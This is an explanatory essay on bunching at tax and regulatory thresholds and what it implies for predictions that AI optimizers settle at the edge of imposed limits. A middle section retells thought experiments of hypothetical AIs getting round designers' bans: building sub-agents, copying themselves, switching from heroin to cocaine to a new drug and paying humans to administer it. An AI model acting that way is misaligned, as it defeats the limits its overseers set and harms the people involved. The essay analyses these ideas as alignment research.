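# Bunching at tax and regulatory thresholds, and what it shows about AI systems under constraints

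## The claim that optimizers stop at the limit

Under the United States Gas Guzzler Tax, a carmaker pays $4,500 on a car rated at 14.5 miles per gallon and $5,400 on one rated at 14.4. Sallee and Slemrod (2010) point out in *Car Notches* that this tenth of a mile per gallon changes the tax by $900.

A threshold is the value of some quantity at which a rule changes. Here the quantity is fuel economy, and 14.5 miles per gallon is one of the thresholds. Economists distinguish kinks, where the rate on the next unit changes, from notches, where the total owed jumps. Shaviro (2010) illustrates a notch with an imaginary 10% income tax on people who earn $100,000 or more. If the tax applies to all of their income, a person whose income rises from $99,999.99 to $100,000 owes $10,000 because of one cent. If the first $100,000 is exempt, the threshold is only a kink, and the next dollar is taxed ten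 cents. Slemrod (2013), in *Buenas notches*, describes a real notch in a US credit for retirement saving. A married couple with an income of $30,000 received a credit for half of the first $2,000 they saved, while a couple with $30,001 received only a fifth, so the extra dollar of income could cost $600.

Bunching means that more people, firms or products sit at or just inside a threshold than would sit there without the threshold. The review article *Bunching* (2016) lists work on it in taxation, social insurance, education, regulation and private pricing. Economists use the size of the cluster to estimate how strongly people respond to an incentive.

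Writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend, similarly expect a system that maximizes a flawed objective to settle at the edge of whatever limits its makers impose. Some cite human behaviour around the letter of the law as support, while warning that people make poor analogies for algorithms. How much the human data can support this prediction depends on exactly what is predicted and why a maximizer would end up at a limit.

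### When a maximizer ends up on a limit

A limit does not always affect what a person chooses. Osborne's *Mathematical methods for economic theory* gives the example of a consumer who cannot spend more than her wealth. Her best choice may be to spend all of it or only part, depending on her tastes and on prices.

Suppose many agents each choose a number. Every agent has a preferred value and likes a choice less the further it is from that value. The preferred values are spread evenly from 0 to 10, so without any rule the choices are too, and the average is 5. Now someone imposes a cap of 6. An agent who prefers 4 still chooses 4, but an agent who prefers 9 chooses 6, the nearest permitted number. The 40% of agents who prefer values above 6 all choose exactly 6, and the other 60% choose what they would have chosen anyway. The average falls to 4.2. A histogram of the choices is flat up to 6,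 has a spike at 6 and is empty above it.

The cap is a binding constraint for the agents in the spike, meaning that it changes their best choice, because they would exceed it if they could. A cap of 9 would bind only 10% of them. A cap of 12 would bind nobody, and everyone would choose as if there were no cap, because a limit beyond an agent's preferred value doesn't affect that agent's choice.

The general condition is that the objective is still rising at the limit. For the agent who prefers 9, a move from 6 to 6.1 would be an improvement, so 6 is the best permitted choice. For the agent who prefers 4, the objective was already falling by the time it reached 6. Mathematicians write this as the Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which students at UC Santa Cruz meet in a version with one limit. Let *f* be the objective, *c* the cap and *m* the best permitted choice. Then there is a number λ, zero or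 greater, such that

f′(m) = λ and λ(c − m) = 0.

Either the best choice lies below the cap, in which case λ is zero and the agent is at an ordinary peak, or it lies at the cap and λ is the slope of the objective there. That slope is what the agent would gain, per unit, from a slightly looser cap. If the objective is −(x − p)², where *p* is the preferred value, then λ at a cap of 6 is 2(p − 6) for every agent with *p* above 6. It is 6 for the agent who prefers 9 and 1 for the agent who prefers 6.5. Both choose 6, so the spike alone does not reveal how hard each of them is pressing on the cap. (Osborne calls a constraint binding whenever it holds with equality at the solution. That wider sense takes in an agent who prefers exactly 6 and loses nothing by the cap.)

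The slope of the objective at the limit shows whether an optimizer will stop there, but only if the objective has a single peak. A household might most like a house of 200 square metres in the suburbs, like a flat of 70 square metres in the centre almost as much, and care little for anything in between. A cap of 120 square metres would lead it to choose the flat instead, well below the cap.

Most tax thresholds also differ from a cap because people may cross them and pay more tax. *A characteristics approach to optimal taxation* (Gillitzer, Kleven and Slemrod, 2017) models consumers who face a higher tax rate on any good with more than a set amount of some characteristic. Consumers who would have stayed below the threshold anyway don't change their choice. Some of those who would have crossed it choose a good exactly at the threshold, while those with the strongest taste for the characteristic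 stay above it and pay the higher rate. The cluster at a tax threshold is therefore smaller than the share of people who would cross it if the rate didn't rise.

An agent whose score rises with every additional unit has no preferred value, so any cap binds it. If all the agents in the example were like that, the spike at 6 would contain 100% of them instead of 40%. Much of the writing on AI assumes this kind of agent.

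### The prediction about AI systems

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has written on the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, set out much of his thinking on the reference website Arbital, including the idea of edge instantiation. According to Arbital's *Edge instantiation*, the best-scoring solution for most objectives that people could write down or teach lies at an extreme edge of the set of possible solutions and looks bizarre to the people who chose the objective.

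The standard illustration comes from Bill Hibbard's proposal to give AI systems the goal of making humans smile. Yudkowsky answered that the highest-scoring outcome would be a universe tiled with microscopic smiley faces. Smaller faces leave room for more of them, so maximizing their number minimizes their size. Russell (2014) stated the general pattern in *Of myths and moonshine*: when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system will often set the others to extreme values. The Alignment Forum post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* argues that this is likely when the system pushes the variables in its objective to unusual values, but less obvious when those variables need only reach plausible ones.

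Edge instantiation is also said to survive attempts to fix it. In Arbital's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, an agent told to fill a cauldron floods the workplace, because more water gives a higher score. The designers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, so it builds other agents, moving less than 50 kilograms in the process, and they flood the workplace. If the designers instead cap the score, giving 1 for four buckets or more and 0 for anything less, extra water no longer raises the score, but a higher probability of a full cauldron still raises the expected score. The agent can raise that probability from 99.9% to 99.99% by making copies of itself that keep refilling the cauldron.

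These are thought experiments, and the article offers the hypothesis that edge instantiation occurs in advanced agents and is much milder in weaker ones. The hypothesis assumes the orthogonality thesis, on which a highly capable system need not care what its makers meant, and that human values are too complicated for anyone to write out in full.

The cauldron story contains a second idea, the nearest unblocked strategy, which is the option most like a forbidden one among those the prohibition does not cover. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an AI whose goal is human happiness. Once it is capable enough to think of giving people heroin, it plans to do so. The programmers add a penalty for administering heroin, and the best remaining plan is cocaine. They penalize every drug on the list of prohibited substances, and the AI turns to research on a new drug that is not on the list.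 They then add a broader ban on drugging people by force, and it plans to pay humans to administer the heroin. After each round, the programmers may well believe they have solved the problem, because the AI behaves acceptably until its range of options grows again.

Arbital attaches three preconditions to this prediction, and uses two board games to show where the problem would not arise:

- The system must be searching for whatever brings about its goal, so that a search blocked at one option can come upon a similar one that serves the same end.
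- The domain must be rich, meaning that nobody can list all the relevant alternatives. Tic-tac-toe is not rich. A designer who forbids the centre square can check every other square and confirm that none is the centre in disguise.
- The designers must lack an exact definition of what they value. Chess is rich, but the rules define a win exactly, so a chess program needs no endless series of patches to tell it which final positions count as good.

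The cap-of-6 example does not meet the precondition about richness, because the agents can choose only a number and no option resembles 7 without being above 6.

In a comment on the article, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed with the basic reasoning. But he thought it unlikely that anyone would build a system that maximizes some stated quantity and rules out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties, because the design looked so plainly hopeless to him. Yudkowsky replied that they might disagree about a more basic question, whether advanced systems will take a maximum over a rich set of options at all. He expected that such systems would.

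### Three predictions in one phrase

The claim that optimizers stop at the limit can mean that the limit binds, that behaviour piles up exactly at the limit, or that behaviour shifts to a close substitute that the rule does not cover. The Jerusalem property tax illustrates all three. Slemrod reports that in 2010 owners in one zone of the city paid 40.68 shekels a year per square metre for apartments of up to 120 square metres and 54.70 for larger ones. Since the higher rate applied to the whole floor area, going past 120 square metres raised the annual tax by about 1,682 shekels. The limit binds a family that would otherwise have bought 130 square metres and now buys something smaller. If many such families buy exactly 120, behaviour piles up at the limit. A family that buys two adjoining apartments of under 120 square metres and knocks down the wall between them is using a close substitute.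 Slemrod mentions anecdotes of people doing this.

To find out whether a limit binds, a researcher needs to compare choices made with and without it. A binding limit may lower the average or leave fewer choices beyond the limit, but it need not produce a spike, as in the example of the household with two favourite homes. The best data come from a rule that appears suddenly. Canada, for example, brought in fuel-economy rebates and taxes with little warning in March 2007, after carmakers had already designed that year's models.

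Most research on bunching looks for pile-ups in the distribution of a single measured quantity, such as taxable income, number of employees or miles per gallon. A spike just inside the threshold, with no other explanation, shows that the limit binds some people and that they can control where they land with some precision.

Near neighbours hardly show up in such distributions, because the behaviour has changed in a way that the plotted quantity doesn't measure. The evidence for them comes from rules that sort things into categories, which Slemrod calls characteristic notches. When Indonesia taxed motorcycles more lightly than cars, manufacturers developed a three-wheeled motorcycle with long benches that seated up to eight passengers. When Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, buyers could soon get a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered seats in the back. Slemrod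 connects such products with the economist Yoram Barzel's 1976 argument that a tax statute cannot cover every dimension of a good, so people shift towards the dimensions it leaves out. Barzel's argument is close to the precondition about rich domains. These case histories show that near neighbours appear, but not how many manufacturers looked for one or how often a ban simply worked.

Bunching at a threshold and switching to a close substitute are sometimes the same response. The United States once taxed arrow shafts of 18 inches or longer, and Gillitzer and colleagues note that manufacturers made arrows of 17.9 inches. The tax threshold depended only on length, so the most similar untaxed arrow was also the one just below the threshold. In the cauldron story the two responses differ, because the agent that builds other agents has no reason to move exactly 50 kilograms and may move far less.

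Edge instantiation implies that limits will bind and that, where a limit applies to the thing the system is maximizing, behaviour will pile up there. The nearest unblocked strategy idea predicts that a system blocked from one behaviour will switch to a similar one that is still allowed. Economists have measured pile-ups far more thoroughly than this kind of switching, so the best human data bear mainly on the first prediction, which is the less alarming one.

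### When stopping at the limit does no harm

Suppose the cap of 6 is the load in tonnes that a bridge can carry, allowing for weighing errors, and the bridge authority has no preference among loads below it. If 40% of lorries cross at exactly 6 tonnes, the authority has what it wanted. Now suppose the authority wanted loads of around 3 tonnes to spare the road surface, and set 6 as an outer bound because it expected few drivers to come near it. The same 40% are now a problem, although no driver has broken the rule, because the limit doesn't express the authority's preference for lighter loads.

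The Gas Guzzler Tax is closer to the second case. The damage from burning fuel does not jump at 14.5 miles per gallon. Over 15,000 miles, a car that gets 14.5 instead of 14.4 burns about seven fewer gallons, and its maker saves $900 in tax. Sallee and Slemrod object to notches because they offer large private rewards for small changes that do the public little good.

Arbital makes the same allowance for AI. If human values were simple enough to specify in full, the most extreme high-scoring strategy would be the one people wanted, so nobody would need to worry about how far the system had gone. The designers in the cauldron story wanted a dry floor, but a limit on the weight the agent could move did not express that.

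## How a kink or a notch draws a maximizer to the threshold

Unlike the agents who faced a cap of 6, a taxpayer can go past a tax threshold if she pays the tax, so something other than a prohibition must keep her at the threshold. Economists explain bunching with a model in which a person trades income against effort. Saez's *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (1999) adapted the model from James Mirrlees's work on optimal taxation and applied it to kinks, and Kleven and Waseem's *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (2012) extended it to notches.

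### How much a person chooses to earn

Each person in the model picks an income *z*, pays a tax T(*z*) on it, and bears a cost for the effort of earning it. Her payoff is

u = z − T(z) − [n / (1 + 1/e)] · (z/n)^(1 + 1/e).

The first two terms are the money she has left. The last is the cost of her effort, expressed in money, and it depends on her ability *n* and her elasticity *e*. This cost rises faster the more she earns. At an income of *z*, earning one more unit costs her (z/n)^(1/e) in effort.

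If the tax takes a constant share *t* of all income, one more unit is worth 1 − t to her. She keeps earning until the effort cost of the next unit has risen to that amount, so (z/n)^(1/e) = 1 − t, and her chosen income is

z = n(1 − t)^e.

With no tax, z = n, so a person's ability is the income she would earn untaxed. The elasticity *e* is the percentage by which her income changes when the share she keeps of an extra unit of income changes by 1%. If *e* is 0.25 and the tax rate is 10%, a person with an ability of 100 earns 100 × 0.9^0.25, or 97.4. If the rate rises to 12.5%, the share she keeps falls by 2.8%, from 0.9 to 0.875, and her income falls by about a quarter of that percentage, to 96.7.

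Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2022), in *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching*, note that the vast majority of the literature uses this version, known as the isoelastic model. It is convenient partly because the payoff counts every unit of money equally. A fixed charge of 2 makes a person poorer but does not change how much she wants to earn, so under a single tax rate, only the rate affects her choice.

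In the model, ability is distributed smoothly across the population. Under a single tax rate, each person's income is their ability times the same constant, so incomes are distributed smoothly too. Any spike in incomes must therefore come from the tax schedule.

### Who stops at a kink

In one example, income below a threshold of 100 is taxed at 10%. If the threshold is a kink, a rate of 12.5% applies only to the part of income above 100.

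A person with an ability of 103 would earn 100.3 if the 10% rate applied everywhere. When she reaches 100, earning another unit would take effort equivalent to losing (100/103)^4, or 0.888, units of income. Below the threshold she keeps 0.90 of each extra unit, which more than makes up for the effort, so she works up to 100. Above it she keeps only 0.875, which is not enough. Her payoff therefore rises up to the threshold and falls after it, so she earns exactly 100.

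By the same test, the people who stop at the threshold *K* are those for whom the next unit would cost between 1 − t₁ and 1 − t₀, where t₀ is the rate below *K* and t₁ is the rate above it. According to Bertanha and colleagues, these are the people whose ability lies between K(1 − t₀)^(−e) and K(1 − t₁)^(−e), or between 102.7 and 103.4 in the example.

It is easier to picture these people by the incomes they would have had if the lower rate had applied everywhere. Multiplying both abilities by (1 − t₀)^e gives incomes from *K* up to K((1 − t₀)/(1 − t₁))^e. The width of that interval, as a fraction of the threshold, is

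Δz/K = ((1 − t₀)/(1 − t₁))^e − 1.

In the example the ratio is 0.9/0.875 = 1.0286, which raised to the power 0.25 is 1.0071. People who would otherwise have earned between 100 and about 100.7 therefore bunch at the kink.

People with higher abilities still earn more than the threshold, but 0.7% less than they otherwise would, because they too keep only 0.875 of each extra unit. Someone who would have earned a little over 100.7 now earns a little over 100, so the distribution has no gap above the spike.

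In the formula, the number of people who stop depends on how responsive they are. If their elasticity is zero, the interval has no width and nobody stops. Tax rates affect the number only through the shares of income kept. Saez points out that a rise from 0 to 10% should therefore have the same effect as a rise from 90% to 91%, since both cut the share kept by a tenth.

The order of the rates matters too. If the rates were reversed, with 12.5% below the threshold and 10% above, the person with an ability of 103 would want to earn 99.6 on the lower side and 100.3 on the upper side. She would choose one of these and never 100. Kleven and Waseem note that a kink like this leaves a hole in the distribution of earnings around the threshold.

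Explaining why people stop at a kink does not require an exact formula for the cost of effort. Goff's *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* uses a general model of choice in which people may differ in how strongly they respond. It mainly assumes that preferences are convex, meaning roughly that each further unit of effort takes more money than the last to be worthwhile. A person with such preferences stops at a kink if she would want to earn more than the threshold under the lower rate and less than the threshold under the higher one. The isoelastic model adds a formula for how many such people there are.

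### Who stops at a notch

Suppose the same threshold is instead a notch, so that anyone who earns more than 100 pays 12.5% on all of their income. A person who earns 100 pays 10, and a person who earns slightly more pays about 12.5. Goff describes a notch like this as a kink combined with a fixed charge of K(t₁ − t₀), which is 2.5 in the example.

Some incomes above the notch make no sense for anybody. A person who earns 102 pays 12.75 and keeps 89.25, although she could have kept 90 by earning 100. To keep 90 at the higher rate she has to earn 90/0.875, or 102.9. Anyone between 100 and 102.9 would have more money and less work at the threshold. This range is the dominated region. Its width as a fraction of the threshold is

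(1 − t₀)/(1 − t₁) − 1,

or 2.9%. The elasticity does not appear in this expression, because the comparison holds for anyone who likes money and dislikes effort. Kleven and Waseem show that as the elasticity shrinks towards zero, the interval of people who move to a notch shrinks only as far as the dominated region. A kink would move nobody in that case.

A person who earns more than 102.9 takes home more than she would at the threshold, but the extra money may not be worth the extra effort. Someone with an ability of 110, for example, would have earned 107.1 under a flat 10% tax. Her best income above the notch is 106.4, of which she would keep 93.1, with an effort cost of 18.6. At the threshold of 100, she would keep 90, with an effort cost of 13.7. Moving to the threshold reduces her take-home income by 3.1 and her effort cost by about 5, so she moves.

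As ability rises, moving down to the threshold means giving up more money and becomes less attractive. The marginal buncher is indifferent between moving to the threshold and staying above it. In the example, she has an ability of 117.4 and would have earned 114.3 without the notch. Her best income above the notch is 113.5, which leaves her 99.3 after tax at an effort cost of 19.9. At the threshold she has 90 after tax at an effort cost of 10.5. Moving there therefore lowers her after-tax income and her effort cost by the same amount, about 9.3. Everyone who would have earned between 100 and 114.3 without the notch earns 100, and everyone with higher ability than hers stays above the threshold.

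To find her, set the payoff at the threshold equal to the payoff at the best income above it:

(1 − t₀)K − [n / (1 + 1/e)] · (K/n)^(1 + 1/e) = n(1 − t₁)^(1 + e) / (1 + e).

The right-hand side is what remains when n(1 − t₁)^e is put into the payoff formula. Next, replace *n* by the income she would have had without the notch, K + Δz, using n = (K + Δz)/(1 − t₀)^e, and divide everything by (1 − t₀)(K + Δz). With x standing for K/(K + Δz), the result is Kleven and Waseem's indifference condition:

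x − x^(1 + 1/e) / (1 + 1/e) − [1/(1 + e)] · ((1 − t₁)/(1 − t₀))^(1 + e) = 0.

*Bunching Techniques to Identify Threshold Effects* (Alosa, 2025) gives the full algebra. The condition relates how far the marginal buncher moves to the jump in the tax rate and the elasticity. No formula gives the distance directly, so it has to be found numerically. In the example, the condition becomes x − 0.2x⁵ = 0.7723, and the solution below 1 is x = 0.8748. With the threshold at 100, the marginal buncher therefore comes down from 100/0.8748 = 114.3. The notch draws people down from as much as 14% above the threshold, compared with 0.7% for the kink.

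Four people show the difference between the two schedules:

| Ability | Income with 10% on everything | Income with the kink | Income with the notch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97.4 | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| 103 | 100.3 | 100 | 100 |
| 110 | 107.1 | 106.4 | 100 |
| 120 | 116.9 | 116.1 | 116.1 |

If there would otherwise be 1,000 people per unit of income around the threshold, about 700 would bunch at the kink and about 14,300 at the notch. The notch also leaves a gap, with nobody in the model earning between 100 and 113.5, the marginal buncher's best income above the notch. People just above her would have earned slightly more than 114.3 without the notch, and the higher rate lowers their incomes by 0.7%.

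A hole this large affects any other threshold inside it. Bertanha and colleagues warn that a notch changes which people stop at a later kink. If the rate in the example rose again at 105, nobody would stop there, because everyone who might have done so would already have moved to 100.

### Why a small notch has a long reach

Most of the notch's pull comes from the fixed charge. If the rate above the threshold stayed at 10% and only the one-off charge of 2.5 applied, the marginal buncher would still come down to the threshold from 13.3% above it. The higher rate adds only one percentage point to that distance.

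The charge works so well because a person loses little by earning slightly less than she would like. At her best income, the last unit she earns is worth almost exactly the effort it takes. Each further unit she gives up is a slightly larger loss, so the total loss grows roughly with the square of the distance from that income. Even a modest tax saving can therefore outweigh the loss from a large cut in earnings.

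If the rate rose from 10% to only 10.1%, a twenty-fifth of the original rise, the kink would draw people from up to 0.03% above the threshold, about a twenty-fifth of the original distance. The notch would still draw them from up to 2.4% above, a sixth of the original distance. So as the rise in the rate gets smaller, the notch's effect shrinks far more slowly than the kink's.

The elasticity affects both, as this table for the original rates shows. Each figure is the width of the interval from which people move, as a percentage of the threshold.

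| Elasticity | Kink | Notch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.7 | 14.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 20.6 |

A large cluster can therefore form at a notch even when people respond weakly to tax rates. A person with an elasticity of 0.1 would cut her income by only 0.3% if her tax rate rose from 10% to 12.5% at every income level, but the notch can lead her to cut it by more than 8%.

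People in real populations have different elasticities, so the upper edge of the hole is less sharp. Kleven and Waseem show that the dominated region would still be empty, since nobody gains by staying there, but that the number of people would rise gradually beyond it. This is because people with low elasticities stay at incomes that more responsive people leave. In the Pakistani tax records they studied, however, many taxpayers were in the dominated region, which the model can explain only by adding obstacles to their choice.

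Some notches reward people for crossing them. The Gas Guzzler Tax falls as fuel economy rises past 14.5 miles per gallon, so the cars that move to that threshold come from below it. Kleven and Waseem point out that their condition does not apply to a notch where the tax falls, although a similar one can be derived. The zero-elasticity result also no longer holds, because reaching the reward takes additional effort, and a person whose effort doesn't respond to money will not put it in.

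### When people cannot land exactly on the threshold

The model so far assumes that people can choose their income to the last cent. Saez found no exact spikes at kinks in US tax returns, but he did find broad humps in a few places. He therefore changed the model so that a person chooses an expected income, and her actual income differs from it by a random amount. For example, a bonus may be larger than she expected, or a fund may pay an unexpected dividend.

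When people can't control their income exactly, the average rate they face rises gradually around the kink instead of jumping. A person who aims at exactly 100 is equally likely to land on either side, so she faces an average rate of 11.25%, halfway between the two. If her error has a standard deviation of 1, she faces an average rate of about 10.1% when she aims at 98 and about 12.4% when she aims at 102. No single income is then the best target for a large group of people, so their targets form a hump around 100, and random error spreads their actual incomes further. In Saez's simulations, the variance of the final hump was about twice that of the error.

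By that rule, the 700 people who bunch at the kink in the example would be spread over five or six units of income. At the peak, they would add about a fifth to the 1,000 people per unit already there. Smaller errors make the hump narrower and taller, while a lower elasticity makes it smaller. Saez simulated a rise in the rate from 15% to 28% at an income of $40,000. With an elasticity of 1, a flat hump was still visible when the error had a standard deviation of $10,000. With lower elasticities, smaller errors made it vanish.

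Saez's hump sits on the kink, not below it. Overshooting a kink costs little because the extra tax applies only to the amount of the overshoot, so people have no reason to leave a margin below it. Risk aversion even pushes the hump slightly upwards, because a cautious person gives more weight to outcomes in which she ends up poor, where the lower rate applies. Saez judged this shift negligible at plausible levels of risk aversion.

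At a notch, earning slightly above the threshold is much worse than earning slightly below it. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2024) models a person who has to pick her income from a scattered set of options, such as jobs, extra shifts or expenses she could claim. Suppose the person with an ability of 103, who would like to earn 100, can choose only between 97 and 101. At the kink she takes 101, which is closer and costs her 0.125 in extra tax. At the notch she takes 97. But if her only choices are 85 and 101, she takes 101 even at the notch, because 85 is too far below what she wants, so she ends up in the dominated region without having made a mistake.

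Across many people, this produces a symmetrical, tent-shaped distribution around a kink. Around a notch the distribution is lopsided, with people spread out below the threshold, a sudden drop at it, and fewer people, but still some, above it. The spread depends on the average distance between a person's options. When Anagol and colleagues fitted the model to South African tax records, small businesses with paid tax practitioners bunched more tightly than other firms, which suggests they could aim more accurately.

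### The safety margin

When crossing a limit brings a heavy penalty and the outcome is partly random, a maximizer aims short of the limit. To see how far short, suppose an agent's payoff rises by one for each unit of outcome up to the limit and stops rising there. If the outcome goes past the limit, the agent also pays a fine of 10. The agent chooses a target, and the outcome equals the target plus a random error that follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The safety margin, *s*, is the distance from the target up to the limit.

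Now let the agent raise its target by a tiny amount δ. If the outcome stays within the limit, the payoff goes up by δ. That happens with probability Φ(s/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. But the chance of overshooting also goes up, by δ · φ(s/σ)/σ, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve, and each overshoot costs 10. At the best target the gain and the loss are equal:

Φ(s/σ) = 10 · φ(s/σ)/σ.

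Overshoots are rare at the best target, so Φ is almost 1 and the condition is very nearly φ(s/σ) = σ/10. Writing out the formula for the bell curve and solving for *s* gives

s ≈ σ · √(2 ln(10 / (σ√(2π)))).

For σ = 0.1, the bell curve has to fall to a height of 0.01, which it reaches 2.7 standard deviations from its centre, so the best margin is 2.7 × 0.1, or about 0.27. For σ = 0.01, the required height is 0.001, which the curve reaches 3.46 standard deviations out, so the best margin is about 0.035.

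An agent with ten times the precision aims almost eight times closer to the limit. It also overshoots less often, about once in 3,700 attempts compared with once in 300. Precision matters much more here than the size of the fine. For the less precise agent, raising the fine from 10 to 100 widens the margin only from 0.27 to 0.35, because the bell curve falls so steeply that a slightly wider margin removes most of the remaining risk.

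The limit binds both agents, since both would aim higher without it. But the less precise agent's outcomes would form a bell curve centred 0.27 below the limit, with no spike at the limit itself, so a researcher who looked only for one would miss the effect.

Manufacturers face the same problem when a product must meet a minimum quality. The handbook chapter *Minimum Variance MV Control* gives the example of a paper mill whose paper must have a minimum thickness. The mill has to set its average thickness above the minimum by an amount that depends on the variance, so if better control reduces the variance, the mill can make thinner paper. An article from AIChE, the American professional body for chemical engineers, summarizes the rule as "Narrow the variance, shift the target", but adds that control specialists look after the variance while someone else is responsible for moving the target.

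Pollution permits offer some evidence that people behave this way around legal limits. Bandyopadhyay's *Do Plants Overcomply with Water Pollution Regulations?* used monthly discharge records from plants across the United States for 1991 to 1999. Plants whose discharges varied more from month to month had lower median discharges, as the calculation predicts. So a plant whose average is well below its permit may still be responding to the permit.

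The safety margin does not explain everything. In a paper for the Environmental Law Institute's workshop proceedings, *Beyond Compliance* (2001), Bandyopadhyay and John Horowitz described a sewage works in southern Maryland that released about 8 milligrams per litre of oxygen-consuming waste, while its permit allowed 20 to 30 depending on the season. They listed other possible causes of such large gaps. The only equipment a plant can buy may clean far more than the permit requires, or the plant may expect stricter rules. Neighbours may press for cleaner water, or a limit on a different pollutant may force the plant to clean up both. The later study found that plants discharged less than the rules allowed even after accounting for the safety margin.

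The evidence from Sweden is more direct. Brännlund and Löfgren, cited in a US Environmental Protection Agency project report, found that discharge limits were binding on pulp and paper mills even though the mills' average discharges were below the limits.

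## How bunching is measured and what the measurement can identify

The model of a kink uses an elasticity to predict how many people will stop at the threshold. Researchers do the reverse, inferring the elasticity from the number of people they count there. To do this, they must estimate the counterfactual distribution, the one that would exist without the threshold, because they cannot observe it. Most of the difficulty in measuring bunching, and most of the argument about it, comes from estimating that distribution.

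### The standard procedure

Most studies follow a method that Chetty, Friedman and colleagues (2011) introduced in *Adjustment Costs, Firm Responses, and Micro vs. Macro Labor Supply Elasticities*, a study of Danish tax records. The researcher divides incomes into narrow bins and counts the people in each. Kleven and Waseem, for example, used bins of 100 Pakistani rupees. The researcher then marks off a window around the threshold that covers every bin the threshold seems to have affected, and fits a smooth curve to the counts outside it. Extending the curve across the window gives the estimated counterfactual distribution. The excess mass is the number of people observed in the window minus the number under the curve.

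In practice, a single regression does all of this:

c_j = β₀ + β₁z_j + β₂z_j² + … + β_p z_j^p + γ_j + ε_j.

Here c_j is the number of people in bin *j*, z_j is the income in that bin, and ε_j is an error. The terms with β make up the curve, a polynomial of degree *p*. Each bin inside the window also has its own term γ_j, and bins outside have none. These extra terms make the regression fit the bins in the window exactly, so those bins don't affect the curve. The sum of the γ's is the excess mass.

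Suppose the bins are one unit wide and there is a kink at 100, where the marginal rate rises from 10% to 30%. The curve gives 100 people in every bin, but the three bins in the window hold 110, 130 and 260. The excess mass is 10 + 30 + 160, or 200 people. That is as many people as two ordinary bins hold, so if nothing else is unusual about the distribution, the people who moved to the threshold would otherwise have earned between 100 and 102. The width of this interval, Δz, is 2% of the threshold *K*. Solving the earlier formula for the interval at a kink gives the elasticity:

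e = ln(1 + Δz/K) / ln((1 − t₀)/(1 − t₁)) = ln(1.02) / ln(0.9/0.7) ≈ 0.08.

The last step is to estimate the standard error, which Kleven and Waseem did with a bootstrap. They took the gaps between the observed counts and the fitted values, drew from these gaps at random to build many artificial sets of counts, and repeated the whole procedure on each set. The standard deviation of the resulting estimates is the standard error. But the regression fits the bins in the window exactly, so all the gaps come from outside it. The bootstrap therefore measures how much the estimate would vary if the counts outside the window had come out a little differently, but it doesn't test whether the curve is right inside the window, where there is nothing to compare it with.

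### How much depends on the researcher's choices

The result depends on the window. If the researcher in the example had left out only the fullest bin, the excess mass would have been at most 160 and the elasticity about 0.06. Both would probably have been lower, because the bins with 110 and 130 people would have raised the fitted curve. A very wide window avoids this but means extending the curve further without data. According to the World Bank's *Ready, Set, Bunch!*, a beginner's guide to the method, early researchers chose the window by eye, and some later ones have used statistical rules. Researchers usually also report how the estimate changes with other windows and polynomials.

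Researchers' choices of polynomial degree and excluded range differ a good deal. To illustrate the procedure in *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*, Marx (2024) used a polynomial of degree 3 for the incomes of US charities and left out $80,000 to $130,000. For household incomes, he used degree 5 and left out $35,000 to $55,000.

The degree of the polynomial can matter as much as the window. Song (2024), in *Identification and Inference in General Bunching Designs*, reanalyzed the tax records of married Americans that Saez had used. With the usual method, the estimated elasticity fell from 0.44 to 0.30 as the degree rose from 7 to 10. This is partly because people who stay above a kink also earn less than they otherwise would, which distorts the counts to the right of the window. Chetty and colleagues correct for this by raising the curve above the threshold in proportion until it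 accounts for as many people as the data contain. Song points out that this doesn't match the isoelastic model, in which the higher rate lowers each person's income by the same percentage and so shifts people to the left. He reversed that shift for every income above the window before fitting the curve, and got an estimate of 0.41 that barely changed for any degree from 5 to 11.

### What a notch adds

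At a notch, the researcher can also measure the missing mass, which is the shortfall on the unfavourable side. The window then has to cover both the pile below the threshold and the thinned-out range above it. Because the people in the pile moved there from above the threshold, a natural place to end the window is where the missing mass equals the excess mass. If the missing mass is larger than the excess mass, some people may have left the data. Marx suspects that some charities drop out of the data this way, by filing late or not at all after they pass a reporting threshold.

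The missing mass is most useful in the dominated region, where nobody gains by staying. People who remain there must be facing some friction, such as inattention or the cost of changing. Kleven and Waseem use the number who remain to estimate how many people do not respond. In the previous section's example, with 1,000 people per unit of income, the dominated region would have held about 2,900 people without the notch. Suppose 1,450 are still there and 5,000 have gathered at the threshold. Half of the people who would have gained by moving did not, so without friction 10,000 might have gathered at the threshold. A pile of 5,000 implies an elasticity of about 0.02, while one of 10,000 implies about 0.12.

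The corrected figure is probably still too low. People further above the notch have less to gain from moving, so the share who would gain but don't move is likely to be higher among them than in the dominated region. For an upper bound, Kleven and Waseem find the income where the observed distribution meets the counterfactual again, and assume that everyone between the notch and that income wanted to move. They consider this bound much less reliable, because it depends on estimating the counterfactual over a long stretch above the notch. Neither method works at a kink, where strong responses with a lot of friction can produce the same pile as weak responses with none.

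### Why the size of a pile does not reveal the elasticity

All of these calculations assume that the curve inside the window is right. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2020) examined this assumption in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2021) and showed that if the distribution of preferences can take any shape, the number of people at a kink gives no information about the size of the elasticity.

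In the example, 200 extra people stopped at the threshold. The calculation gave an elasticity of 0.08 because the curve put 100 people in each unit of income above 100. But suppose there would have been only 50 people per unit between 100 and 104. Then the same 200 people came from an interval twice as long, and the elasticity is about 0.16. Other densities give other answers:

| People per unit of income just above the threshold, without the kink | Length of the interval they came from | Elasticity |
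|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 4 | 0.16 |
| 25 | 8 | 0.31 |

A thin stretch between 100 and 104 would not show up in the data, because everyone in that stretch has moved to the threshold, and a kink leaves no gap above the threshold. In every row of the table, the researcher sees about 100 people in each unit below the threshold, 200 extra people at it, and about 100 in each unit above it.

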